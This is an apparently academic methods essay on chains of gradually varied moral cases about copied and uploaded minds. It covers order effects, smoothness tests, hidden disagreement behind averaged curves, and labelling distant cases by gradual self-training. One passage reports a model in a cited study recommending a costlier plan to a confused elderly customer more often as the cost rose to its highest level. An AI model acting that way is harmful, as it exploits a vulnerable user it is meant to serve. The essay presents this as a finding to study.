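4. *Reword each case.* The rewordings should change the point of view as well as trivial details, and some should ask for the explanation before the verdict. Somebody then has to check them. When two reviewers read 100 of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewritten dilemmas, all 100 kept the original conflict, but only 94% passed every check.
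5. *Run an upward and a downward pass.* New judges see the whole chain in one session, from the lowest-numbered case to the highest, with their earlier answers still in view. Another group sees it in the opposite direction.
6. *Run a random pass.* A further group sees every case in a shuffled order. Any difference between this group and the people who saw one case each comes from seeing the other cases, without a steady march in one direction.

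The separate verdicts from steps 1 to 4 make up the verdict curve. The passes show how far judging the cases one after another would have moved it. For a chain of ten cases, 60 answers per case make 600 separate answers per model, and 60 passes of each kind add another 1,800. Collecting these 2,400 answers from a model is cheap. The same design with people would take 780 participants, one for each separate answer and one for each pass.

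A downward pass has to start from a firm verdict, and the target doesn't have one. The builder can instead continue the chain beyond the target to a second anchor with the opposite verdict, and start there. In the hospital example, the file could lose detail until it is an ordinary brain scan, which the hospital may delete. The invented figures below are percentages of judges who call the hospital's act wrong.

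| Case | Judged alone | Upward pass | Downward pass | Upward minus downward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A patient under anaesthetic | 99 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| 2. A complete scan that could become a living brain | 75 | 84 | 68 | 16 |
| 3. A complete scan that could run only as software | 45 | 60 | 34 | 26 |
| 4. A scan that has lost half her memories | 35 | 46 | 25 | 21 |
| 5. A scan that has lost all her memories but keeps her character | 20 | 26 | 15 | 11 |
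| 6. An ordinary brain scan | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The upward judges start with a killing and keep saying "wrong" for longer, while the downward judges start with a harmless deletion and keep saying "not wrong" for longer. The positive differences in the last column are therefore hysteresis, and they average 18.5 points over the four middle cases. Negative differences would be enhanced contrast. At case 3 the majority verdict depends on the order, so anyone who had run only one pass would have reported a clear verdict opposite to the majority in the other pass.

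Small differences don't prove that order was harmless, because judges who switch late can cancel out judges who switch early. It helps to calculate the differences for each model and each wording separately before averaging them.

With a model, the researcher can also find the cause of the effect by rerunning the passes with the earlier cases still shown but the model's answers to them removed. If the difference disappears, those answers caused it. If it remains, the earlier cases were enough to shift the verdict.

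### Yes, no and "unclear"

A forced yes or no is easy to count and makes it obvious where each judge's answer changes along the chain. But if 50% of the answers are yes, half the judges could be sure of yes and half sure of no, or all of them could be guessing. Asking a model the same question repeatedly can separate the two, since its answers will barely vary if it isn't guessing, but most surveys ask each person only once.

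Ratings can show gradual changes that yes-or-no answers miss, such as when judges think C4 is slightly less serious than C0 but still very wrong. However, a midpoint rating can be ambiguous: on Schwitzgebel and Cushman's scale, 4 meant "neither good nor bad", but someone who couldn't decide might also choose it. Ratings also don't prevent order effects, which Schwitzgebel and Cushman found using this scale.

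Offering an "unclear" option can change the results considerably. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva let models respond freely, without instructions, 21.0% of the responses to the original dilemmas contained no verdict, compared with 2.0% or less in two versions that asked for one. The share of verdicts blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Forcing an answer evidently produced many verdicts that the models wouldn't otherwise have given.

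Free responses are harder to score. Two people who sorted a sample of them into the five categories agreed on 66.1%, and on 88.7% when they only had to say whether the response blamed the narrator. Offering "unclear" as a fixed choice is simpler.

Judges can also overuse that choice, and examples in the prompt can make them do so more often. In one test by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, four worked examples led the untrained Gemma model to call 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas irresolvable, up from 5.

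A good compromise is to offer "yes", "no" and "unclear", then ask the judge to rate his confidence. Anyone who answers "unclear" should say why. If the case leaves out a fact, the builder can add it and ask again. If the judge has all the facts and can't decide, more thought might help. If he thinks there is no right answer, as someone might about the half-replaced brain at C3, that is a considered verdict, which a forced choice would have hidden.

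### Learning from the chain or being led by it

Judging each case alone has a drawback, because seeing other cases can improve a verdict. Suppose a judge says at C4 that ending the woman would be less serious because she now thinks with electronics. Then he reads C2, where electronics do the work of one brain region, and notices that they didn't bother him there. The comparison may lead him to decide that he was wrong about C4, or help him see that the amount of living brain is what matters to him.

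Distortion is a change in a verdict that the judge wouldn't defend if they knew its cause. Schwitzgebel and Cushman define bias similarly, as the influence of factors that philosophers, on reflection, wouldn't accept as legitimate. Hardly anyone would cite having read Push first as a reason for their verdict on Switch.

The two passes allow a partial test. Afterward, the researcher can show both groups all the cases side by side, so that everyone has the same information, and let them revise their answers. If the upward group still puts case 3 at 60% and the downward group at 34%, the remaining gap must come from the order. If both groups settle at about 50%, the order no longer matters, and learning is a reasonable explanation for why their answers differ from the separate verdicts.

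Agreement between the groups would also be evidence that the judges aren't simply reasoning that each step is too small to matter. That reasoning should lead the groups to opposite verdicts, because the upward group started from "wrong" and the downward group from "not wrong". But both groups could still share a prejudice, for instance against anything stored on a disk, and seeing more cases might only strengthen it.

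Judges can also be asked for their reasons, but the order of the cases may shape those too. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's earlier study, order also influenced which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. A judge who says "a copy with her memories has her plans too" seems to have learned more than one who says "I'd already said yes to the last one", but he may sincerely hold that principle only because of the order in which he saw the cases.

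Researchers therefore need to test the reason judges give on people who never saw the chain. If judges conclude that what matters is whether the woman's plans survive, the researcher can write two new cases that differ only on that point and give each to a fresh group. A large difference between the groups' verdicts would support the reason. Without one, the judges may have acquired the reason by working through the chain.

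## Testing whether verdicts change smoothly

Once a researcher has collected separate verdicts on each case, she can plot them in order along the chain and look for abrupt changes. If a judge answers only yes or no, and answers differently at the two ends of the chain, the verdict must switch somewhere between two neighbouring cases. An abrupt change therefore isn't necessarily a mistake, even though neighbouring cases differ so little.

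### Why a consistent judge has to jump

Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov (2015), in *Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making*, treat the heap of sand as a puzzle about how people classify piles, and leave aside which piles really are heaps. They start with a consistent judge, who gives the same answer every time she sees a given case. π(x) is her answer to case x in a chain from x₁ to xₙ.

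1. Suppose she gives every pair of neighbours the same answer, so that π(x₁) = π(x₂), π(x₂) = π(x₃), and so on up to π(xₙ).
2. Then π(x₁) = π(xₙ).
3. So if her answers to x₁ and xₙ differ, her answers to at least one pair of neighbours must differ too.

This holds however small the steps are and whatever the question is about. The general version of the result doesn't require a way to measure differences, only a decision about which cases count as close to which. Dzhafarov (2016), in *A note on the reverse mathematics of the sorites*, also states the equivalent claim that if close cases always get the same answer, no series of close cases can connect two cases with different answers. Someone who is sure that no small change ever matters and that the two ends deserve different verdicts therefore has to deny that small changes lead from one to the other.

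If the judge also never returns to her old answer after changing it, the chain has a single boundary, and a researcher can find it by repeatedly halving the chain. The researcher asks about the middle case, then about the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. In a chain of 1,024 links, this takes ten questions.

The boundary may well be arbitrary. The Dzhafarovs imagine three people who must agree on which numbers between 0 and 1 count as "close to 1". The three could draw the line at 3/4 or at 3001/4000, and they have no reason to prefer either. The Dzhafarovs suspect that the paradox of the heap of sand is so persuasive partly because people notice that they can't justify any particular boundary, and wrongly conclude that there can't be one.

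They also hold that an arbitrary choice can't be right or wrong, which is easier to accept about numbers than about killing. But even someone who thinks there is a correct boundary for killing can agree that a judge hasn't made a mistake merely because her yes-or-no answers change abruptly.

Real judges don't always give the same answer to the same case. Verheyen, White and Égré (2019), in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, asked 60 students twice, in two sessions, whether each of 132 items belonged to a category, for example whether chess is a sport. The students often changed their answers. For judges like these, the Dzhafarovs replace the single answer with a probability, p(x), that the judge says yes to case x.

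A probability that is 1 at one end of the chain and 0 at the other must also change somewhere along it, but unlike a yes or no, it can change by a tiny amount at each link. The Dzhafarovs compare this with a big rusty balance. It seems absurd that a single extra atom could tip the balance, but much less absurd that, when the pans are nearly level, one atom could very slightly raise the chance of its tipping.

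Turning the probabilities back into verdicts, by counting 0.5 or more as a yes, reintroduces the jump. Sauter and Schirmer therefore measure shifts in probability separately from flips across 0.5. A fall from 0.95 to 0.55 isn't a flip, but a much smaller move from 0.51 to 0.49 is. A test of smoothness should use the probabilities themselves, or ratings.

### The smoothness condition

Let p(x) be the share of yes answers to case x, let d(x, y) be the size of the difference between cases x and y, and let L be a limit that the researcher chooses. The verdicts are smooth if every pair of neighbours satisfies

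|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y)

If a link has a d of 1 and L is 0.1, the share may change by at most ten percentage points across that link. For ratings, the average rating replaces p.

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) used it to define fairness in a computer system, such as one that chooses which credit card to advertise to each person, as treating similar people similarly. The system gives each person a probability for each possible outcome, and the gap between two people's probabilities may not exceed the distance d between the people. With only two outcomes, one of their measures of that gap is exactly |p(x) − p(y)|. They need no separate L because they build it into the scale of d.

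Dwork and colleagues point out that a system can always meet the condition by giving everyone the same probabilities, so they combine it with a further goal, such as minimizing the advertiser's losses. A judge who rules every act morally wrong would also meet the condition, as would one who decides each case by tossing a coin.

In a chain, smoothness limits the verdicts near the anchor but doesn't settle the verdict on a distant target. Suppose everyone says yes at the anchor and the share saying yes can change by at most 0.1 per link. After three links, the share must still be at least 0.7. After ten, it could be anywhere from 0 to 1. It could fall by 0.1 at every link or stay at 1 throughout, and both curves would count as smooth.

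Smoothness can also conflict with another quality that people want in an AI system. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine language models as agents facing moral dilemmas and scored them partly on decisiveness:

D = 1 − 4 × (the average of p(1 − p) over the cases)

A model that always answers yes up to some case and always answers no afterwards scores 1. A model whose probability of answering yes falls from 1 to 0 in ten equal steps scores only 0.4, because that probability is close to 0.5 for many of the cases.

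Both standards are reasonable, but they suit different probabilities. In a survey, a share of 0.5 may just mean that people disagree. But if a single AI system deletes stored minds with probability 0.5, it will treat two identical minds differently half the time. It would do better to let its confidence change smoothly and act on a fixed cut-off.

### Who decides how different two cases are

Dwork and colleagues consider choosing the similarity measure d one of the hardest parts of their proposal. Ideally, d would record how similar two people truly are for the task, but they would accept the best approximation society can agree on. They say a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and it should stay public and open to revision. Eight years later, Ilvento (2019) wrote in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* that the lack of such a measure had kept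 the idea out of practical use.

Ilvento proposes working out the distances from the answers of a human arbiter who knows the field and has no explicit biases. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019) notes that people find it hard to put a number on such a distance, and that Ilvento relies more on comparisons. A builder could do the same by asking a separate panel which of two links is the bigger change. The copied-mind chain has nine links, so the panel would make 36 comparisons.

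A researcher could also infer d from verdicts people have already given. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) does this with human judgements about predictions of reoffending, partly because such judgements may be easier to obtain than new comparisons. But if she then tested the same verdicts for smoothness, the test would be circular, because a link where the verdicts jump would get a large d, and a large d allows a large change in verdict. She could avoid this by inferring d from other people's verdicts on other chains.

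*Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) describes a method that doesn't need a stated d and learns from a weaker kind of human feedback. For a chain, this could mean showing a reviewer two neighbouring cases with their shares and asking whether the gap between the shares seems acceptable. But a reviewer who could reliably answer that question about copied minds would have little need for the chain.

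None of these methods makes d morally neutral. The step from C3 to C4 removes the last living neurons, so someone who thinks a living brain is essential will call it enormous, while someone who cares only about memories will call it trivial. Counting neurons is neutral, but the count may be irrelevant to the moral question.

The most a researcher can do is fix d before seeing any verdicts, publish it, and repeat the test with values of d that people with different views would choose. A jump that breaks the limit for every one of these values doesn't depend on one person's idea of what counts as a small change.

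### The copied-mind chain in figures

The invented figures below show the share of judges who say that ending the being (from C7 on, one of the two copies) would be as wrong as killing an ordinary adult. A hundred judges consider each case, and each judge sees only one case.

| Case | Share of yes answers | Change from the case before | Standard error of the change | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
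| C0. An ordinary adult | 0.98 | | | |
| C1. A cochlear implant | 0.98 | 0 | 0.020 | 0 |
| C2. One brain region replaced | 0.97 | −0.01 | 0.022 | 0.5 |
| C3. Half the neurons replaced | 0.93 | −0.04 | 0.031 | 1.3 |
| C4. All the neurons replaced | 0.78 | −0.15 | 0.049 | 3.1 |
| C5. The chips in a cabinet | 0.74 | −0.04 | 0.060 | 0.7 |
| C6. A simulated body and world | 0.70 | −0.04 | 0.063 | 0.6 |
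| C7. A second machine in lockstep | 0.25 | −0.45 | 0.063 | 7.1 |
| C8. Lives apart for a minute | 0.35 | +0.10 | 0.064 | 1.6 |
| C9. Lives apart for a year | 0.66 | +0.31 | 0.067 | 4.6 |

The standard error measures how much a change would typically vary by chance if the researcher drew new judges. For shares p and q with 100 judges each, it is √(p(1 − p)/100 + q(1 − q)/100). The drop of 0.45 from C6 to C7 is about seven standard errors, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The drop of 0.04 from C4 to C5 is less than one standard error and might disappear in another sample.

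The common threshold of two standard errors is too low here. Even if there were no real change at any of the nine links, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one would reach it. With a threshold of three standard errors, only the changes at C4, C7 and C9 count as real.

A real change can still be smooth. Suppose d is 1 for every link and L is 0.2. The drop at C4 is within the limit, but the drop at C7 exceeds it by 0.25, or about four standard errors. The rise at C9 exceeds it by 0.11, which is under two standard errors, so the true change might be within the limit. If the panel had rated the step from a minute to a year twice as big as the others, the limit for that step would be 0.4, and the rise would be within it.

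The result also depends on how the researcher measures a change in the verdicts. Dwork and colleagues offer a second measure, based on the ratio between two probabilities instead of the difference. Between C3 and C4, the no answers more than triple, from 7 to 22. Between C6 and C7, the yes answers fall from 70 to 25, a factor of 2.8. The ratio is therefore larger for the change from C3 to C4. A ratio that starts from seven answers is very imprecise, but it is worth checking when even a small chance of a terrible decision matters.

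The fall at C7 and the rise to C9 need a separate explanation. Libert and colleagues' test for such reversals divides the net change from one end of a chain to the other by the total movement along the way. A curve that only rises or only falls scores 1. In the copied-mind chain, the net change is 0.32 and the total movement is 1.14. The formula subtracts 0.31 from the total to account for the back-and-forth that chance alone would produce, so the score is 0.32 ÷ 0.83, or about 0.39.

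In one of the dilemmas, an AI agent decides whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. The extra cost has five levels, from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the plan 96% of the time at the lowest level and 2% at the highest. GPT-5.4 recommended it less and less often up to the fourth level, then more often at the fifth. That increase is hard to defend, because only the price had changed.

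Libert and colleagues apply the test only where one quantity grows and everything else stays the same. The copied-mind chain doesn't meet that requirement, and its fall and later rise are what one would expect from judges who care about how much would be lost.

From C7 on, only the time apart grows, and the share rises with it. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* allows one-way rules, such as a rule that A must do at least as well as B. A one-way rule that ending a copy is no less serious after a year apart than after a minute would be easier to defend than any exact value of d.

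The scale chosen for time also greatly affects whether verdicts seem to change smoothly. If d counts minutes, the step from C8 to C9 is more than 500,000 times as long as the step from C7 to C8. A limit on change per minute that is just loose enough to allow the rise of 0.31 over the year would allow a rise of less than a millionth in the first minute, so the actual rise of 0.10 there would look like a huge jump. If d instead counts each tenfold increase in time as one step, the rise from a minute to a year is only 0.05 per step. But that scale can't include zero, so the distance between C7 and C8 is undefined.

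### What to do about a jump

When a link breaks the limit, the researcher can work through five steps. The example is the drop from C6 to C7.

1. *Repeat it.* A new group of judges should consider both cases. The largest of nine changes is likely to have had some help from luck, so the second group gives a fairer estimate of its size.
2. *Reword it.* The standard error takes no account of wording. Libert and colleagues gave each model five wordings of every case, with the same facts and figures, and collected 100 answers to each. For eight of the nine models, the share of one answer differed by more than 50 percentage points between wordings somewhere in the study, and for one model by 99. At C7 the word "copy" might by itself suggest something of less value. The researcher should reword C6 and C7 in the same style and calculate the drop separately for each wording.
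3. *Insert finer cases.* If the drop spreads out over the new links, the old one was just too coarse. If nearly all of it stays in one link however finely she divides the gap, the judges are responding to something that changes there.
4. *Name the feature.* The finer cases should help to separate the possible explanations, and fresh judges can then test the likeliest one.
5. *Ask whether that feature can justify the jump.* Some features can, even when the cases look almost alike. The word "copy" plainly can't.

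The second step may be less discouraging than those figures suggest. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports a check in which language models rated dilemmas in three wordings. A model's most common rating stayed the same across wordings in only 50% to 75% of the dilemmas, but its ranking of them hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.87. A jump depends on how two cases compare, so it may remain after rewording even if both ratings change. But neighbouring cases in a chain are much more alike than separate dilemmas, so rewording is probably more likely to change their order.

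For the third step, the researcher could drop the rule that nobody has saved a backup. In the new cases, only one machine is running, but somebody has stored an earlier version of the woman's mind and will start it if her machine stops. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Case | Share of yes answers |
|---|---|
| C6. No other version exists | 0.70 |
| A stored version is ten years old | 0.69 |
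| A stored version is a year old | 0.64 |
| A stored version is a month old | 0.49 |
| A stored version is a day old | 0.38 |
| C7. A second machine runs in lockstep | 0.25 |

No link now exceeds 0.2, so the jump has disappeared. The figures also help with the fourth step, because most of the fall happens before a second mind is running. Doubts about whether two machines contain two minds therefore can't explain it. The judges seem to be weighing how much of her life would be lost. If the share had stayed near 0.70 until the second machine started, those doubts would have been the better explanation.

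For the fifth step, the researcher can look for the same feature in a case with a settled verdict. Suppose an ordinary woman has a devoted sister who knows all her plans and would carry them out. Nobody thinks that this makes killing the woman less wrong. Judges who said no at C7 can reply that the sister has none of the woman's memories and isn't loved by the woman's friends in the same way. The reply is fair, but it commits them to the more exact claim that the plans, the memories and the friends' love all have to survive together.

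If nobody can name a feature, the researcher has reason to trust the verdicts near that link less, though she still doesn't know which side is mistaken. Changing the figure for C7 to 0.5 would make both the fall and the later rise gentler, but it wouldn't reflect any better judgment of C7.

### When the smooth curve is the misleading one

Suppose ten judges consider a chain with ten links. Each says yes at the start and no at the end, and each changes their mind once, at a different link. The share of yes answers falls evenly, by exactly 0.1 at each link, even though every judge switched from yes to no in a single step.

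Psychologists have long known about this problem from studies of learning, where averaging over a group can hide how suddenly many of its members learn. *Slow or sudden*, a review of research on learning curves, quotes a warning from the 1930s that only the study of individual animals gives valid information about their behaviour. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* describes the same problem in people and animals who learn to sort things by a rule. Some may discover the rule early and others late, so average performance rises gradually even if each learned it all at once.

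A smooth curve can hide two kinds of disagreement. *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity* examined how people decide what belongs to everyday categories. For fruits, furniture and vegetables, the simplest explanation was that everyone used the same criteria but drew the line in different places. For fish, insects, sciences, sports and tools, some people used different criteria.

In the copied-mind chain, judges might agree that living brain tissue matters but differ over how much is enough, or some might care about tissue and others about memories. A compromise cut-off could make sense for the first disagreement, but it wouldn't address the second. The nearly equal shares of yes verdicts at C6 and C9 could hide a disagreement of the second kind. If the same 100 people had judged both cases, with 70 saying yes at C6 and 66 at C9, as few as 36 of them might have said yes to both.

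To find out whether verdicts change smoothly, the researcher has to plot each judge's verdicts separately, as *Most quantifiers have many meanings* does for people's use of words like "most" and "many". This is easy with a language model. People would each have to judge several cases, preferably in a shuffled order and over several weeks. Asking them about each case twice also helps to distinguish people with firm cut-offs, who will repeat their answers, from people who are guessing, who often won't.

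A curve can also be smooth because the judge missed an important change. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 short descriptions of good or bad acts and changed their meaning by altering a few words, or even a single letter. Language models and 374 people rated the acts from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Each person saw either the original or the altered versions.

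| Original act | Altered act | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | Cutting it off to shave him | −2.94, then 0.48 | −3.90, then −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | Campaigning to free rightfully convicted ones | 2.60, then −1.35 | 3.86, then 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | Setting traps to kill rats | −2.78, then 1.24 | −3.96, then −1.59 |

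Over all 30 pairs, people's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.42. The ratings from Llama 3.1 and Centaur, a version of Llama trained on the results of psychology experiments, moved by 1.18 and 1.25 points. Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models were following the wording more than the meaning. All these models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

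On a chain whose cases use nearly the same words, a model with this fault would produce a smooth curve. A researcher can check for it by adding a pair of cases that differ by a word or two but clearly deserve different verdicts. In one, the woman has asked the hospital to switch off her machine, and in the other she has asked it not to. If the model's verdict is nearly the same for both, its smooth curve along the rest of the chain is no evidence of good judgement.

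## Extending a chain past the point where humans can judge

Near the end of a chain, the cases may be so strange that people can't judge them reliably. A builder could have an AI system judge those cases instead. People would judge the first few cases, and the system would learn from their verdicts and label the next ones. A developer would then retrain the system on its own labels, and it would label the cases after that.

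In the copied-mind chain, people might judge everything up to C2, where electronics do the work of one brain region, and the system would label everything from C3 on. It would never have to make a big jump between cases, but after C3 it would learn from answers that nobody had checked.

### How errors add up

If each link in a ten-link chain preserves the right verdict with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the probability that all ten do is 0.95^10, or about 0.60.

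That figure treats a single mistake as fatal. With a yes-or-no verdict, a second mistake can undo the first, because it turns a wrong "no" back into a right "yes". The final verdict is right whenever the number of mistakes is even. If the chance of a mistake at each link is e, the probability of an even number after n links is

(1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ) / 2

If a chain starts from a correct yes-or-no verdict and each link has an independent 5% chance of reversing it, the probability that the final verdict is correct after ten links is (1 + 0.9^10)/2, or about 0.67. After fifty links it is about 0.503, hardly better than tossing a coin.

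Smaller steps help only if the chance of a mistake at each step falls faster than the size of the step. A chain of ten links that each succeed with probability 0.95 has about a 0.60 chance of succeeding throughout. If halving the steps also halves the chance of a mistake, the chain has twenty links that each succeed with probability 0.975, and its overall chance of success is still about 0.60.

Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the system has learned a wrong rule from the human verdicts, such as that nobody can wrong a being stored on a disk, and that it makes no other mistakes. The whole chain then has a 0.95 probability of being right, much higher than 0.60. But shared mistakes are harder to catch. If mistakes were independent, a builder could run the chain on 101 separate systems and take the majority verdict, which would almost certainly be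 right even if each system was right only 67% of the time. If all 101 had learned the same wrong rule from the same human verdicts, they would all agree on the wrong answer.

Retraining can also make later mistakes more likely, because a wrong label at C3 becomes part of the training for C4.

### Gradual domain adaptation

Machine-learning researchers call this procedure *gradual domain adaptation*. A *domain* is a batch of examples of one kind, such as photographs from one decade. People have labelled the first domain, and a series of unlabelled domains connects it to a very different target domain. A moral version would therefore need many cases at each stage. For C3, it might use a thousand stories about people with chips in place of half their neurons, some of whom want to live and some of whom have asked their doctors to let them die.

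Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, analysed a simple method called gradual self-training.

1. A model learns from the human labels in the first domain.
2. It labels the examples in the next domain.
3. A new model learns from those labels.
4. The new model labels the domain after that, and so on until the target.

In one of their tests, a model sorted American high school yearbook photos by gender. After training on 2,000 labelled photos from 1905 to 1935, it was right about 98% of other photos from those years, but only 75% of photos from 1969 to 1973. Retraining it directly on its own labels for the later photos raised that 75% to 77%. Retraining it gradually on its own labels for 14,000 photos from the years in between raised it to 84% instead.

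In retraining, the new model must be *regularised*, meaning that it must keep a clear gap between the yes-cases and the no-cases, and the labels must be a plain yes or no instead of a probability. Unless both conditions are met, the old model may already fit its own labels as well as any model could, so retraining needn't change it. On a set of rotated handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 84% to 46% without regularisation and to 44% with probabilities as labels. Plain labels have a drawback for moral cases, because a verdict that was 51% yes becomes a plain yes, and the next model can't distinguish it from a firm one.

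### When a direct jump gets everything wrong

Kumar and colleagues also construct an example in which jumping directly to the target gets every case wrong, but adding one intermediate step gets every case right. Each case has two features, A and B. The table gives their values for the yes-cases. The no-cases have the same values with the signs reversed.

| Stage | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
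| Labelled cases | 1 | 1 |
| Middle cases | 1 | 1/3 |
| Target cases | 1 | −1/3 |

At the start, both features fit the labels, and the model happens to use B. By the target case, B's relationship to the correct label has reversed, so the model labels every yes-case "no" and every no-case "yes". Retraining it on those labels repeats the mistake.

On the middle cases, B still has the right sign, so the model labels them correctly. But B is now too weak to separate the two groups clearly, and regularisation makes the new model rely mainly on A. The new model then gets every target case right. The history of "death" is similar, with a heartbeat as B and the chance of recovery as A.

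The stop helps only because A was the right feature. If B had been the right one, the unlabelled cases would have looked the same, and the model would still have switched to A. It would then have got every target case wrong, while a model that jumped directly to the target cases would have got them all right.

Kumar and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the yes-cases and the no-cases each move only a little at each step. If B were the right feature, the yes-cases would jump from A = 1 to A = −1 between the middle and the target. But nobody can check that assumption without knowing which cases are the yes-cases.

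### How fast the error can grow

Under these assumptions, Kumar and colleagues prove that after T steps the model's loss is at most

β^(T+1) × (α₀ + s), where β = 2 / (1 − ρR)

The loss is 0 for a case the model gets right by a clear margin and 1 for a case it gets wrong. α₀ is the initial loss, and s is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of examples grows. ρ is the furthest any case moves in one step, and 1/R is the margin that regularisation is meant to keep between the cases and the model's dividing line. The proof requires ρ to be smaller than that margin.

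If the steps are half as big as the margin, β is 4. After ten steps, the bound is 4^11 (about four million) times the starting loss. Since the loss can't exceed 1, the bound is informative only if the starting loss is less than one in four million.

The bound is a worst case, but Kumar and colleagues give an example in which errors do grow exponentially. All the no-cases lie far to the left of the model's dividing line, and the yes-cases lie to the right, except for a few just to the left of it. The model labels those few "no", and when it learns from its own labels, the line stays where it is. More yes-cases then drift towards the line in one step and cross it in the next, and each group that crosses is twice as big as the one before.

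| Steps taken | Share of all cases that the model gets wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 2.5% |
| 6 | 4.5% |
| 8 | 8.5% |
| 10 | 16.5% |

A line further to the left would have classified every case correctly. The model doesn't find that line because its own labels always agree with its current one.

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove a much more hopeful bound:

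final error ≤ ε₀ + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

Here ε₀ is the initial error, Δ is the average shift per step, and n is the number of examples in each domain. O omits constant factors, and Õ also omits logarithmic factors. Each step now adds to the error instead of multiplying it.

The two results are compatible because they use different measures of shift. Kumar and colleagues use the largest distance that any single case moves, while Wang and colleagues use a kind of average over all the cases. In the example with the drifting yes-cases, the largest distance hardly changes, but the number of cases that move doubles each time, so the average shift grows about as fast as the error.

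Wang and colleagues' bound also implies that there is a best number of steps. More steps give the model more examples to learn from, but they also add labelling errors. They estimate the best number as

T* = max{ L/Δmax , Õ((1 + Δmax√n)^(−2/3)) }

L is the distance from the first domain to the target, and Δmax is the largest average step allowed, so L/Δmax is the smallest number of steps that can cover the distance. The other quantity balances the extra examples against the extra errors. Because the formula leaves out constants, a builder can't use it to decide whether to write ten cases or forty. But the general pattern did appear in the paper's experiments on four datasets, where adding steps first reduced the error on the target and then increased it.

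The term TΔ is the total length of the path, so detours increase it. A chain that gives the woman a robot body and later removes it is longer than one that doesn't, and gets no closer to the target.

### Results on digits, photographs and sums

The order of the examples matters as well as their number. Kumar and colleagues compared four ways of using the same starting labels.

| Method | Accuracy on digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees | Accuracy on the later yearbook photos |
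|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Retraining on the target only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Retraining on all the unlabelled examples at once | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The paper also reports a test of a bad path for the digits. Each step replaced a twentieth of the upright digits with fully rotated ones, instead of rotating every digit a little further. Although the batches changed gradually, each digit was either upright or fully rotated, and accuracy was only 33.5%. Someone building a chain of cases would make the same mistake by filling the middle with a mixture of ordinary patients and finished copies.

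*Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of intermediate domains. Accuracy on digits rotated by 45 degrees was 50.3% with no intermediate domains and 75.5% with four. On the yearbook photos, it was 73.3% with none and 82.0% with four.

They then generated artificial domains by interpolating between real ones, which is closer to what a moral chain requires. With four real domains to interpolate between, this raised accuracy on the digits to as much as 86.4%. With no real intermediate domains, the artificial ones slightly lowered it, to between 47.2% and 48.5%. When the digits changed in brightness instead of angle, artificial domains alone raised accuracy from 40.5% to 79.1%. So invented cases can help, but only if they resemble the cases that would really lie in between.

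More recent methods do better. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.0% on rotated digits and 87.6% on the yearbook photos. Its method learns a continuous path from each domain to the next and keeps checking the model against the original labelled examples so that the meaning of the labels doesn't drift. The size of the improvement is hard to judge, because some of the older results in the paper's comparison match figures from papers that rotated the digits by different angles.

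Other researchers have let models produce their own training answers for harder and harder problems. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained a small model to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written backwards. In each round, the model answered 50,000 sums that were one digit longer and then trained on its answers. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, without any more correct answers from the researchers.

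The same approach failed on multiplication and mazes, where errors accumulated, until Lee and colleagues filtered out suspect answers by length or majority vote. They also kept the original correct examples in the training data throughout. A moral chain could similarly include the human verdicts in every round of training.

The quality of the starting model matters more than one might expect. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model finds routes through grids of connected rooms. It labels a larger grid by solving each room separately and joining the routes.

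| Starting accuracy on one room | Average expected on 2 to 13 rooms if each room succeeded independently | Average after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 79.9% | 25% | 19.4% |
| 99.4% | 96% | 80.9% |

The middle column raises the one-room success rate to the power of the number of rooms, so the figure for two rooms is 0.799². Both models did worse than that. A likely reason is that they were trained on their own mistakes, though longer routes may also be harder to learn.

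Shin and colleagues found two other kinds of failure that could easily occur in moral chains. In one, every part is right but the combination is wrong. Adding 1160 and 2245 in two-digit blocks gives 33 and 105, and joining these without carrying gives 33105 instead of 3405. A judgement about a copied mind could go wrong in the same way if losing a living brain and losing a living body each seemed harmless but mattered together.

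Sometimes the parts don't contain what is new about the whole. In one experiment, a model had to find the longest run of repeated symbols in a string, using labels built from two shorter strings. Its accuracy was high overall but close to zero when a run across the join was three symbols longer than any run in either part. Judgments about single minds may likewise leave out whatever is new about having two copies, and a good average score could hide this.

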